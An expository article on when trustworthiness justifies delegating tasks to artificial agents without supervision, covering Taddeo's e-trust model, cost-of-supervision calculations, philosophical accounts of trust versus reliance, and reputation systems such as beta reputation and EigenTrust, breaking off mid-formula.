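# Trustworthiness as a basis for delegating tasks to artificial agents without supervision

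## Delegation, supervision and what trustworthiness is meant to guarantee

An artificial agent is a software or robotic system that acts on its own towards a goal and adapts to its surroundings. When one agent delegates a task to another, it can choose whether to supervise the work. Trustworthiness is the property of the second agent that would justify leaving it unsupervised. *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (Taddeo, 2010) describes it as the guarantee that the agent will act as expected without supervision. Such a guarantee is useful because supervision takes time and computing power that the first agent could use for other tasks.

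A company might let a purchasing agent order its office supplies. The purchasing agent finds a seller, agrees on a price and passes the payment to a second agent, which has access to the company's bank account. The payment agent has to read the invoice, find the right account number and send the right sum exactly once. The purchasing agent can watch each step and stop the transfer if the account number does not match the seller's. Or it can move on to the next order and learn of any mistake when the seller complains. Most payments will go through correctly either way, and watching those payments will not have changed the outcome.

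### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

The agent that hands over a task is the trustor, here the purchasing agent, and the agent that is to carry it out is the trustee. An agent delegates when it pursues its own goal through another agent's action. Delegation is the normal way of working in a distributed system, where several agents or computers work together by exchanging messages and none does or sees everything.

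The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the trustee, from trust, which is an attitude of the trustor. Either can exist without the other. A careless trustor may trust a payment agent that misreads one invoice in five, and a nervous one may keep watching an agent that has never made a mistake.

The word "attitude" is awkward for software, because a program may have no attitudes, or none that an outside observer can detect. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining trust behaviourally, as reducing one's monitoring of another agent's actions. An observer can see this reduction whatever kind of agent is involved. If the reason for the reduction is included, trust becomes a decision to delegate and supervise less because the trustor judges the trustee trustworthy.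 Taddeo calls trust in digital settings e-trust. Trust and trustworthiness are both relative to a task, so a payment agent may be trustworthy for paying invoices but not for negotiating prices.

Reliance is broader than trust. To rely on something is to depend on it to work, whether or not one watches it, and without supposing that it has motives. People rely on their alarm clocks and, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, on the weather. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length, distinguishes trust by the possibility of betrayal. A broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner, but a friend who breaks a promise betrays him, because he was counting on the friend's goodwill. On this view,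 nobody could trust a payment agent in the full sense, since it has no goodwill to withhold. Other philosophers require only a low risk that the trustee will fail to act, and their critics object that this leaves no difference between trust and mere reliance. If trust is instead defined by reduced supervision, a purchasing agent that delegates the payment and then watches every step relies on the payment agent without trusting it.

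The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person with a real guarantee of someone else's conduct would have no need to trust. Taddeo's trustor still runs a low risk that the trustee will let it down. The trustor relies on evidence, chiefly a track record, meaning the recorded outcomes of the trustee's past actions on that kind of task. It reduces supervision when the trustee's past performance is above a level called the trust threshold.

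### What supervision does and what it costs

Supervision, or monitoring, means spending resources to find out how the trustee is acting, with the option to step in. Its most obvious use is to detect faults, but detection is worth little without the power to correct them. A supervisor who sees that a payment agent has entered the wrong account number, for example, needs to be able to hold the transfer until the agent has read the invoice again. Supervision can also prevent faults, because an agent that adjusts its conduct to the chance of getting caught may behave better when it expects to be watched. *Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) distinguishes these effects. "Pushing or influencing control" aims to prevent a violation or mistake, while "safety, correction, or adjustment control" aims to prevent the damage once one has happened. Supervision has no deterrent effect on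 payment software that runs the same steps whether or not it is watched, though it can still correct the software's faults.

The burden of supervision is easy to underestimate. Perret and colleagues describe an online buyer who cannot easily tell whether a seller has sent the advertised goods or a fake, and may need a lot of time to find out. Reviews from earlier buyers help, but someone has to work out which are genuine, and programs that generate plausible text may make that harder. Monitoring an AI agent can involve simulating the execution of its source code, which takes computing power. Supervision can also harm the work itself. According to Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), a trustor with too little confidence checks so often that it causes interference and conflict, and specifies the task so closely that the trustee's knowledge of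 the local situation goes unused.

*How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) counts as supervision only the effort a trustor plans to put into monitoring after it has chosen a particular trustee. Looking up the payment agent's reputation beforehand also takes effort, but that is part of choosing the trustee. The distinction matters for any claim that trust saves effort, because a trustor that has stopped monitoring may have shifted its effort to vetting.

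A result check covers only the finished work. The purchasing agent doesn't monitor the payment as it is made, but compares the bank statement with the invoice afterwards. This often takes less work than following every step, and it leaves the trustee free to work in its own way. But the check may come too late to recover the money, and it misses any problem that doesn't show in the result. The statement would show the right sum paid to the right seller even if the payment agent had sent the company's bank details to a stranger along the way.

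Some of the literature does not distinguish supervision from checking results. Loi and colleagues use a definition of monitoring from a 2010 work by Castelfranchi and Falcone that includes finding out whether an action "has been successfully executed", which a delegator could do by reading a bank statement. A buyer who examines delivered goods is also checking a result. A delegator who stops following the steps but still reads the statement has given up less than "without supervision" suggests.

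### Competence, willingness and control

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust as the mental counterpart of delegation, consisting of beliefs about the trustee. The core beliefs are that the trustee can produce the result (competence) and that it will do what the trustor needs (disposition). When the trustee has goals and beliefs of its own, disposition becomes willingness, meaning that the trustee has decided to act and will persist in that intention. The trustor also believes that it needs the trustee, or at least does better with it than without it, and that the goal will be achieved.

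Later work still pairs competence with willingness. In *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022) apply the pairing to an artificial agent that must decide whether to rely on a human teammate. They propose estimating the teammate's competence and willingness from behaviour the agent can observe, such as how well the person performs a task and how often they abandon one.

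The account yields a number. Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply the strengths of four beliefs, each between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Opportunity stands for the belief that circumstances will let the trustee act. Because the four beliefs are multiplied, values of 0.95 each give a degree of trust of only about 0.81. Multiplying them also assumes that they are independent, which is a strong assumption, since an agent that finds a task hard may be more likely to abandon it.

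The economist Oliver Williamson argued that talk of trust in commerce adds nothing to the calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the notion would be redundant if trust were only a subjective probability, but they argue that the same probability can have different sources and that a sensible trustor responds to the sources. For example, two payment agents might each succeed with probability 0.98, one failing because the bank's connection drops and the other because it misreads account numbers. A better connection would prevent only the first agent's failures, while the second agent's errors call for a more competent agent or for somebody to check the numbers. Castelfranchi and Falcone call confidence in the trustee's own powers internal trust, and they observe that a trustor needs less of it to delegate when the environment is safe.

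*Trust and control* argues that where there is control there is no trust, and vice versa, but only for this inner part of trust, the strict trust *in* the trustee. To delegate, a trustor needs a broader, global trust that the task will succeed, and control can make up for a lack of strict trust. A purchasing agent that doubts the payment agent may still delegate to it if the bank holds every transfer for an hour and allows cancellation. The purchasing agent must then trust the bank's hold to work, so control also requires trust. Monitoring sometimes even increases strict trust, by making the trustee more willing or more effective.

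How much monitoring is compatible with trust is disputed. Baier, whom Loi and colleagues quote, wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", which leaves room for some of each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether vigilance beyond some threshold rules out trust. Loi and colleagues avoid a cut-off by treating trust as a quantity. With the trustee's perceived reliability held fixed, more planned monitoring means less trust, and full trust means no monitoring.

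### When leaving the work unwatched pays

The purchasing agent still has to decide about today's payment. The rule that follows is a simple illustration, constructed for this purpose and not taken from the literature. Suppose that the task succeeds with probability p when nobody watches, that a correct result is worth V, and that a failure costs L. Supervision costs m and, when something goes wrong, repairs the fault with probability q. Without supervision the trustor can expect

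pV − (1 − p)L.

With supervision some of the faults turn into successes, at the price m:

[p + (1 − p)q]V − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − m.

The difference between the two is (1 − p)q(V + L) − m. Each repaired fault is worth V + L, because the trustor gains the value of a correct result and also escapes the loss. Skipping supervision therefore pays when

m > (1 − p)q(V + L).

Suppose the payment agent succeeds 98 times in 100, supervision repairs nine faults in ten, and a correct payment is worth 10. If a failure costs 90, supervision is worth at most 0.02 × 0.9 × 100, or 1.8. If a failure costs 9,990, it is worth at most 180. A purchasing agent that has to spend 2 on supervision should therefore supervise the high-stakes payment but not the low-stakes one, although the payment agent is equally reliable in both. Spending 2 would be a waste if the payment agent failed less than once in 45 low-stakes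 payments, or less than once in 4,500 high-stakes ones.

The rule compares delegating with and without supervision, but it doesn't determine whether to delegate at all. With a possible loss of 9,990, even supervised delegation has an average payoff of −10, before subtracting the cost of supervision. A purchasing agent with any better way of making that payment should not delegate it.

Loi and colleagues use a similar rule. They define the stakes of a delegation as pG − (1 − p)L, where p is the probability of success, G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. In their model, p rises with the money that the trustor plans to spend on monitoring. Their example is Claire, a chief executive whose team has a project that would bring in $150,000 or lose $100,000. She puts the chance of success at 60% without monitoring and at 86% if she spends $65,000 on it. Monitoring raises the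 stakes from $50,000 to $115,000, but the increase equals its cost, so Claire can expect no net financial gain from it. This result depends on the linear relation between monitoring and success that Loi and colleagues chose for the example. They use the example to measure how much Claire trusts her team. For one setting of the model's free parameter, her trust is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no monitoring.

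A low q also tips the rule against supervision, so a trustor can be right to save money by not supervising an agent that has done nothing to earn trust. Loi and colleagues describe a trustee that misunderstands feedback, or forgets and ignores corrections. Supervising it achieves almost nothing, so the trustor does better to leave it unsupervised and give it only simple tasks. Yet it is less trustworthy than a trustee that absorbs corrections, which might well be worth supervising more closely.

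The rule also holds p fixed, which leaves out deterrence. If the prospect of being watched raised the payment agent's reliability from 0.98 to 0.99, the limit for the low-stakes payment would rise from 1.8 to 1.9. If watching interfered with the agent's work, the limit would fall. More seriously, the rule leaves out the size of a single loss. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model includes a threshold of "acceptable damage", beyond which the trustor refuses a risk no matter how unlikely the failure or how large the possible gain. A company with 10,000 in the bank has good reason to set that threshold below 9,990.

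The trustor still has to estimate p. Castelfranchi and Falcone speak of over-confidence when the trustor thinks better of the trustee than the trustee deserves, and also when the estimate is correct but the trustor accepts too much risk because of it. More evidence would help with a poor estimate, but collecting it also takes time, and they recommend stopping once the next piece is worth less than the time needed to collect it. For the low-stakes payment that point may come quickly, but establishing a failure rate below one in 4,500 takes many thousands of recorded payments.

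## Taddeo's 2010 model: choosing a trustee by its track record

People trust one another for many economic and psychological reasons, and the weight of each changes from case to case. Taddeo therefore starts with artificial agents, which she takes to have no feelings or other mental states. They decide by criteria that a designer wrote or that they learned under a designer's rules, so an observer can know exactly why one of them trusted another. She hopes this simpler setting will make the basic features of trust easier to identify.

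Her agents are also fully rational. Such an agent can compare any two options, and it either prefers one or is indifferent. If it prefers a first seller to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. It always chooses an option it ranks highest. Taddeo accepts that human trust involves more than rational choice, but she thinks designers could build artificial agents that choose this way.

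### Success ratios and the threshold

Taddeo objects that earlier accounts look only at the trustor's beliefs about the trustee. She wants the trustor to look at results as well. It calculates the trustee's trustworthiness as a ratio:

trustworthiness = successful actions ÷ all actions performed towards a similar goal.

The trustor trusts only agents whose ratio is above the trust threshold. The designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can calculate it from the average performance in the system. Taddeo places it above that average, because a rational agent looks for the trustee that will best help it reach its goal. The threshold also has a minimum, which depends on the risk and advantage to the trustor of doing the task itself, because it would make no sense to trust an agent that brings more risk for the same advantage.

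Suppose that five payment agents have success ratios of 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99, and that the purchasing agent would get 93 payments in 100 right on its own. The minimum of 0.93 excludes the first agent, and the average of 0.954 also excludes the second. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.97, two agents remain, and the purchasing agent picks the one with 0.99.

The average is a doubtful guide to how reliable a trustee needs to be. If all five agents had poor records, the best of them would still exceed the average, and only the minimum would keep the purchasing agent from trusting it. If all five had perfect records, the average would be 1, and the purchasing agent would have to treat them all as untrustworthy because none could exceed it.

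An average also doesn't reflect the stakes. In the earlier example, skipping supervision was worthwhile if the payment agent failed less than once in 45 low-stakes payments or once in 4,500 high-stakes ones. Those limits correspond to thresholds of about 0.978 and 0.9998, so a payment agent with a ratio of 0.98 meets only the first. A designer could set a separate threshold for each kind of payment, but Taddeo gives no formula for doing so.

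An older model did include the stakes. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, proposed that an agent should cooperate with another when its trust in that agent, for the situation at hand, exceeds a "cooperation threshold":

threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust).

With a risk of 0.5, competence of 0.8, general trust of 0.7 and importance of 0.6, the threshold is 0.2. Doubling the risk doubles the threshold, while greater competence or trust lowers it. This threshold determines whether the agent cooperates at all, whereas Taddeo's determines whether it can cooperate without supervision.

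Marsh admits that his formula sometimes gives absurd results. General trust can be negative, so a competence of 0.3 and a general trust of −0.8 add up to −0.5. This makes the threshold negative, so the agent sets a very low bar for a partner it distrusts and thinks incompetent. If competence and distrust cancel out exactly, the threshold is infinite. He suggests that later work might take general trust out of the formula again.

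Marsh is also unsure whether importance should raise or lower the trust an agent requires. An agent that wants a job done well should demand more trust when the job matters more, but an agent in a hurry may have to accept less because somebody has to do the job. For urgent cases, Marsh offers a second formula that divides by importance instead of multiplying by it. But he measures importance on a scale up to 1, so the second formula gives a higher threshold than the first for the same importance, which he calls paradoxical.

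His agents also differ in how they use their past trust in another agent. An optimist goes by the highest level it can remember, a pessimist by the lowest, and a realist by the average. Taddeo's agents all use a success ratio, which is closest to the realist's method, so any two that see the same record will calculate the same trustworthiness.

### Similar tasks and first meetings

A success ratio applies only to one kind of goal. In Taddeo's example, an agent is trustworthy for collecting data about a user's recent online purchases but not for protecting that user's privacy. Somebody therefore has to decide which past tasks are similar enough to count. A payment agent with 980 successes in 1,000 payments might have failed in 15 of its 20 foreign payments. Its ratio would be 0.98 for all payments, more than 0.99 for domestic ones and 0.25 for foreign ones. A purchasing agent that used the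 overall ratio for a foreign payment would greatly overestimate the chance of success. Narrower categories avoid this mistake but leave fewer past cases to judge by.

Medical software has this problem. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) discusses programs that detect skin cancer from images. Many match or outperform doctors in tests, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin. A good average score does not reveal that weakness if the test images include few patients with dark skin.

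Taddeo's agents do not trust a potential trustee that has no track record. She compares two agents that have just met to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who at first deal with each other without trust. Such agents can still interact, and trust develops if the outcomes are good enough. Trust is also possible between agents that will meet only once, because the record covers everything the trustee has done, alone or with others, and any agent in the system can consult it. For example, a trustor that has never dealt with a payment agent can rely on the experience of agents that have.

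### Trust as a property of a relation

Taddeo defines e-trust as a property of the relation between a trustor and a trustee, not as the trustor's belief that the ratio is high enough. The trustor has a goal, and the trustee can do something towards it. The trustor chooses to reach the goal through the trustee's action, and selects the trustee rationally, on the basis of its trustworthiness. E-trust is the property this relation then has of minimising the trustor's effort and commitment.

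Taddeo writes a purchase made with e-trust as T(P(A, B, g)). A is the buyer, B is the seller and g is the thing for sale. P is the relation of purchasing, and T is e-trust, which applies to that relation. Logicians call P a first-order relation because it connects individual things, and T a second-order property because it belongs to a relation. The purchase can also happen without e-trust, but then the buyer spends time finding out about the seller first.

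The usual alternative treats A's trust in B, written T(A, B), as a separate relation alongside A's purchase of g from B. Taddeo rejects this because T(A, B) includes no task, so trusting an eBay seller would then mean trusting the seller to be a good lawyer or a good astronaut. She argues that even a buyer's general trust in a seller's honesty covers all the sales between the two, and so still applies to relations of selling.

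The argument works against a bare T(A, B), but not against T(A, B, g), meaning that A trusts B to supply g. This also limits trust to a task, without making it a property of another relation. The advantage of Taddeo's version is that it directs attention to how the purchase proceeds. An observer can look for e-trust in the buyer's effort without attributing a belief to a program.

Taddeo claims that the trustor saves the effort of performing the task and of supervising the trustee. The first saving comes from delegation, with or without trust. Suppose that the purchasing agent needs ten seconds to make a payment itself, four to supervise the payment agent making it, and one to look up the payment agent's record. Delegating with supervision saves six seconds. Trusting the payment agent saves three more, because a one-second lookup replaces four seconds of supervision. Trust would save nothing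 more if the lookup took as long as the supervision.

### The formula for levels of e-trust

Taddeo also proposes a way to measure e-trust from the outside. Time and energy are quantities, so an observer can record what share of its resources a trustor uses. If x is that share, between 0 and 1, the level of e-trust is

y = (1 − 2x)³.

A trustor that uses a tenth of its resources has a level of (1 − 0.2)³, or 0.512. At a quarter, the level drops to 0.125. At a half it is 0, which Taddeo calls neutral. Above a half, the level is negative and the trustor spends most of its resources supervising the trustee or doing the work itself, which she calls e-distrust. The power has to be odd because an even one would make the negative values positive, and distrust would be scored as trust.

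Taddeo allows other odd powers and says the power represents how friendly the context is. The values for powers of 3 and 5 are as follows.

| Share of resources used (x) | Level with power 3 | Level with power 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.512 | −0.328 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

A higher power represents a friendlier context, where agents face fewer dangers and supervise less. A trustor that still spends a tenth of its resources on supervision therefore shows less trust there than it would elsewhere. With power 5, it would have to cut its spending to about 6% to reach 0.512 again. The effect reverses when x is above a half, although Taddeo states it as general. A trustor that spends 90% of its resources gets −0.512 with power 3 and −0.328 with power 5, so heavy supervision counts as milder distrust in the friendlier context,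 the opposite of what her reasoning would suggest.

Taddeo stipulates the power and does not derive it from measurements of agents. It represents the context, the trustor's needs and the urgency of the task together, and a user of the formula sets it according to how much weight these factors should have. The neutral point of one half is also a choice. Within one context, the formula can rank trustors from more to less trusting, but any decreasing function of x would give the same order, and the figure 0.512 has no meaning beyond its place in that order.

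A larger gap is that the formula omits the success ratio. A trustor that uses no resources gets the maximum level of 1, whether its trustee has succeeded 99 times in 100 or has never done the task. Taddeo's definition excludes the second case because it requires a rational choice based on trustworthiness, but an observer who measures only resources cannot tell the two cases apart.

Her example of two bank customers illustrates this. Both let their bank pay their bills automatically. The first has read reviews, met an employee and seen that the bank has paid every bill so far. The second picked a bank at random because he doesn't want to think about bills. Neither supervises the bank, so both would score 1. To include the second customer, Taddeo gives a more general definition in which the trustor only has to *consider* the trustee trustworthy. That suits a general theory of trust, which also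 has to cover foolish trust. But under this definition, little supervision is no evidence that the trustee deserves trust.

### What a record can guarantee

Taddeo compares trustworthiness to the founding year under a shop's name, as in "Smith & Son 1878", which the owners offer as a guarantee that good work will continue. She also describes trustworthiness as a measure of the probability that the trustor will gain and of the risk that the trustee will not act as expected. The second description fits the model better, because a success ratio supports a prediction without making it certain. A shop that has satisfied customers since 1878 may still change hands, and its work may get worse.

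Predicting an agent's performance from its track record assumes that the future will resemble the past. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes trust in a technology as naïve when it depends on that assumption alone. The paper is about people's trust in robots, but a program makes the same assumption when it relies on another program's record. A payment agent may perform differently after a software update or once it encounters a new form of invoice. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* accordingly treats trustworthiness as relative to a time.

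A success ratio calculated over an agent's whole history reacts slowly to such a change. Suppose a payment agent has succeeded in 980 of 1,000 payments, and an update then makes it fail half the time. Its ratio would stay above a threshold of 0.95 for about 66 more payments, of which it would get about 33 wrong. This delay would occur even if the purchasing agent saw every result immediately. Counting only recent payments would reveal the change sooner but make the ratio less stable.

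The conditions under which the trustee earned its record also matter. Since nobody trusts a new agent, its first trustors will often supervise it. For example, a payment agent might get 90 payments in 100 right by itself, while a supervisor repairs nine of the ten faults, so that 99 payments reach the seller correctly. If the record counts all 99 as successes, the ratio is 0.99, and the purchasing agent stops supervising. One payment in ten then goes wrong. To avoid this, the supervisor has to record each repaired fault as a failure. This correction does not work for an agent that behaved well because somebody was watching, since there were no faults to record.

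Stopping supervision can also cut off evidence of how well the trustee performs. Suppose the payment agent has 98 successes in 100 supervised payments and then makes 100 more unsupervised. Ten of these go wrong. In four cases the seller receives too little and complains, and in six the seller receives too much and says nothing. If the purchasing agent counts every payment without a complaint as a success, it records 96 successes and calculates a ratio of 194 in 200, or 0.97. The true ratio is 0.94, and for the unsupervised payments alone it is 0.90. If the purchasing agent instead records only the payments it has observed, the ratio stays at 0.98 however badly the payment agent performs.

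Taddeo calls the process of choosing highly trustworthy trustees self-reinforcing, since a high threshold keeps the risk low. If failures go unobserved, the process can reinforce a mistake. The payment agent gets more work because of its good ratio, and it keeps that ratio because the additional failures aren't recorded.

In some accounts, the lack of new evidence is part of what trust means. Zanotti and colleagues describe a view that Andrea Ferrario and his co-authors developed for medical AI. A doctor first relies on a system while continually updating her beliefs about its performance. She trusts it once she stops updating them and simply relies on it. On this view, a trustor that keeps its estimate up to date does not yet fully trust. The purchasing agent would be better off with a little less trust, at least if it can easily get new evidence.

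Checking results can supply that evidence. The purchasing agent can stop following each step and still compare the bank statement with the invoice, which would reveal all ten faulty payments. The agent gives up some of the saving but keeps adding to the record. The record would still miss faults that leave no trace in the result. In one of Taddeo's examples, a surveillance drone's data-collecting system trusts a broadcast system not to disclose its images to the wrong users. Checking the images that arrived would not reveal such a disclosure.

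### Trust or mere reliance

Baier's requirement of goodwill would rule out trust in a payment agent even if its success ratio were 0.99. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, compares three accounts of trust. The rational account defines trust as a prediction, based on past behaviour, that the trustee will do what is needed. The affective account also requires goodwill. The normative account requires the trustee to act from a commitment for which others can hold it responsible. AI systems can be competent, people can have confidence in them, and people are vulnerable when they fail. But AI systems do not have goodwill, and Ryan argues that responsibility for their actions belongs to those who develop and use them. That leaves only the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance, not trust.

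Taddeo's model is a rational account in this sense. Ryan illustrates what such an account misses with a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. His past behaviour is faultless, so on the rational account the women could trust him, but Ryan thinks they can only rely on him. Whichever word we use, the employer's good record depends on the threat of sanctions, so it gives the women little reason to expect good treatment if the threat disappears. A trustor that is about to stop supervising needs to know whether the trustee's record depends on supervision in the same way.

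Taddeo names Helen Nissenbaum as an opponent of e-trust who sees the lack of physical contact and social pressure online as an obstacle to trust. In *Securing Trust Online*, Nissenbaum (2001) identifies three obstacles: people online may not know who they are dealing with, they lack information about the other's personal characteristics, and the setting in which they meet is often unclear to them. But her subject is trust in people and organisations. She sets aside trust in computer systems, which she calls "confidence", for practical reasons and says that it deserves separate but equal treatment. Her obstacles therefore count mainly against trust between human strangers on the Web, and give little reason to think that one program cannot trust another.

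Taddeo's defence rests largely on her definition of e-trust. If e-trust is what reduces the trustor's effort when it has chosen a trustee for good reasons, then programs without feelings can have it. In *The case for e-trust*, Taddeo and Floridi similarly describe trust in general as a decision to depend on another agent's foreseeable behaviour. A critic who thinks that trust requires goodwill will reject both descriptions, so the definitions alone cannot settle whether such programs can trust.

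Durante (2010), in *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?*, attributes the disagreement partly to different views of predictability. Those who think we can only rely on artificial agents, not trust them, treat predictability as an absolute value and hold that trust requires a human relation. Others accept trust in artificial agents and regard predictability as relative, because interacting agents always produce some outcomes that nobody foresaw. On this view, a trustor has to deal with uncertainty much as a person does.

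Two other philosophers, Buechner and Tavani, try to include machines by broadening what can be trusted. According to Ryan, their argument builds on Margaret Urban Walker's idea of "default trust". People in a familiar city or hospital count on everyone there to behave in the usual way, without picking out particular individuals. Buechner and Tavani extend this to networks of people and software, such as an auction on eBay. Ryan answers that the bidders trust the company and its staff but merely rely on the algorithms. In one of Buechner and Tavani's own examples, a passenger can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan argues that the passenger can likewise trust the airline without trusting each of its parts.

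Ordinary speech is weak evidence that machines can be trusted. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, argues that if we can trust only someone who can betray us, then all these people are mistaken, and the critics must explain the mistake. But Zanotti and colleagues observe that people use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably in everyday language, so the speakers may mean only that the car works.

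Another approach bases trustworthiness on obligations instead of goodwill. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, Simion and Kelp derive an artificial agent's obligations from its functions, some of which come from its designers' intentions and others from a history of successful performance. An agent is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to fulfil these functions. A payment agent could then be trustworthy without caring about anyone. Its record would be evidence that it will do what it is supposed to do, and would also help determine what that is.

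Zanotti and colleagues agree with Ryan that prediction alone does not distinguish trust from reliance. They conclude that trust in AI and trust between people are separate notions with a common core. In both, reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and trust also gives a vulnerable trustor an ethical guarantee. Between people that guarantee may come from goodwill or moral obligation, while for AI systems it comes from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. The proposal keeps the phrase "trustworthy AI", but it offers little support to Taddeo's model, in which a high success ratio is enough.

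Much of this dispute makes no difference to the purchasing agent's decision, because the cost of supervision, the chance of a fault and the loss from a wrong payment are the same whether we say that it trusts the payment agent or relies on it. The dispute does matter after a failure, when a company that has lost money to a faulty payment agent will want compensation from a person or a firm. Ryan worries that calling machines trustworthy lets the companies behind them avoid responsibility. The dispute also affects the choice of evidence, because a trustor that accepts the ethical requirements of Zanotti and colleagues has to examine how the trustee treats third parties, which a count of correct payments does not show.

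### Designers, and Taddeo's later warning

When a program decides whom to trust, its designer has already made much of the decision. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf describe trust as a decision to delegate, which in an artificial agent may be no more than an if-then instruction combined with a probability calculation. The trustor expects to gain by trusting, but that expectation may be the designer's and may not be represented anywhere in the source code. If the purchasing agent's designer writes "skip supervision above 0.97", the designer has decided how much of the company's money to risk, perhaps without the company ever seeing the number.

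They add that good outcomes encourage the trustor to go on trusting. A programmer can write this cycle into the code, or it can arise in the data relationships that a neural network learns from examples. In the second case, there may be no line of code that contains the threshold. This weakens Taddeo's reason for starting with artificial agents, which was that an observer can know their criteria exactly.

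Grodzinsky and colleagues also differ from Taddeo on missing information. They hold that the less a trustor knows about a trustee, the higher the risk and the more trust it needs. In her model, an agent without a record gets no trust. The two claims are compatible if the first is about how much trust a delegation would require and the second is about how much a rational agent would give. Someone who delegates to an unknown agent without supervision, as the careless bank customer does, needs a great deal of trust and has no evidence to support it.

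In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017), Taddeo applies her account to societies in which people and machines work together. She still holds that "delegation without supervision characterises the presence of trust". In her example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop is closed. Bob neither walks to the shop to check nor asks Alice how she knows, so he avoids both kinds of effort that trust saves in the original model. Without trust in doctors, teachers and drivers, people would spend much of their time supervising others' work at the expense of their own.

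Taddeo's main change is to warn about too much trust as well as too little. Too little limits what a system can do, but too much can dissolve it, because nobody controls or coordinates anything. In what she calls "trust and forget", people delegate to a technology, stop thinking about it and remember it only when something goes badly wrong. Supervising every run of a machine-learning program would take so much time that using it would be infeasible, but the tasks are too important to leave entirely unsupervised.

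Her example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Taddeo quotes an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that among defendants who did not reoffend over two years, the software had wrongly rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. A single success ratio for all defendants would not have revealed this difference, because finding it required comparing outcomes between the groups.

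Better design can help a little. Taddeo suggests messages reminding users that an algorithm chose their search results, or that its output may not be objective. But she thinks such measures solve only particular problems, and calls for general rules on transparency, human oversight and liability. In 2019 she went further and argued for continued monitoring in cyber-security. Oversight takes up some of the time that trust was meant to save, and neither the threshold nor the formula from 2010 provides a way to calculate how much oversight is worth keeping.

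## Reputation records shared among agents that have never met

In Taddeo's model, an agent can trust a stranger based on the stranger's record with others. Her example of a shared record is Web of Trust, a service that combines users' ratings of websites into scores that anyone can check before deciding whether to trust a site.

In the reputation systems that Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe, the parties to a transaction rate each other, and the combined ratings help others decide whether to deal with them. A bad rating reduces an agent's future business, which gives it a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching. A shared record can therefore replace some of the deterrence that supervision provides. It can't replace all checking, because a trustor has to look at the finished work to rate it honestly.

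### Estimates from short records

By success ratio alone, an agent with 5 successes in 5 attempts looks better than one with 47 in 50. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, propose an estimate that also reflects the length of the record:

estimated reliability = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2).

The agent with 47 successes in 50 attempts gets 48/52, or 0.923. The agent with 5 in 5 gets only 6/7, or 0.857, and an agent with no record gets 0.5. The formula gives the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the results so far. Before any results, the curve is flat, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This has the same effect as crediting each newcomer with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matter less as real results come in.

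Using a flat starting curve means assuming that a newcomer is as likely to work well as not. That estimate of 0.5 is too low in a market where nearly every agent works well and too high in one full of fakes.

An agent that has never failed in n attempts has an estimated failure rate of 1/(n + 2). To get below the earlier limits of one failure in 45 low-stakes payments and one in 4,500 high-stakes payments, the payment agent would need 44 and 4,499 payments without a failure, respectively.

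Jøsang and Ismail combine the experience of several trustors by adding up their counts of successes and failures. One trustor's 20 successes and 1 failure and another's 27 successes and 2 failures make 47 successes and 3 failures. The addition is valid only if the reports are independent, so no experience may be counted twice. Their discounting formula can also weight ratings according to who gives them. A positive rating from a rater with 1,000 good ratings of its own counts almost in full, one from a rater with three good ratings and no bad ones counts half, and one from an unknown rater counts for nothing.

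Their system can also give older ratings less weight. Each time a new rating arrives, it multiplies the weight of all the older ones by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. This helps with the payment agent whose success ratio stayed above 0.95 for about 66 payments after a faulty update. With a factor of 0.98, its estimate would typically fall below 0.95 after two payments. But a single ordinary failure would have the same effect, because this factor reduces the whole record to the weight of about 50 ratings. Even an agent that never failed could not get above 51/52, or 0.981, so it could never qualify for high-stakes payments.

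### Weighting each rating by the rater's standing

To decide how much to discount a rating, a trustor needs to know the rater's standing, which depends on ratings by other raters, whose standing it also needs to know. The EigenTrust algorithm avoids this regress by calculating all the raters' standings together. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, in which computers called peers download files directly from one another and some peers supply fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*).

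Each peer i first subtracts its bad downloads from peer j from its good ones, which gives a balance s_ij. It sets negative balances to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that its ratings of all the other peers add up to 1:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) ÷ Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

A peer's trust value is then the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the trust value of the peer that gave it. The update rule for peer i is

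new t_i = (1 − a)(c_1i t_1 + c_2i t_2 + … + c_ni t_n) + a p_i.

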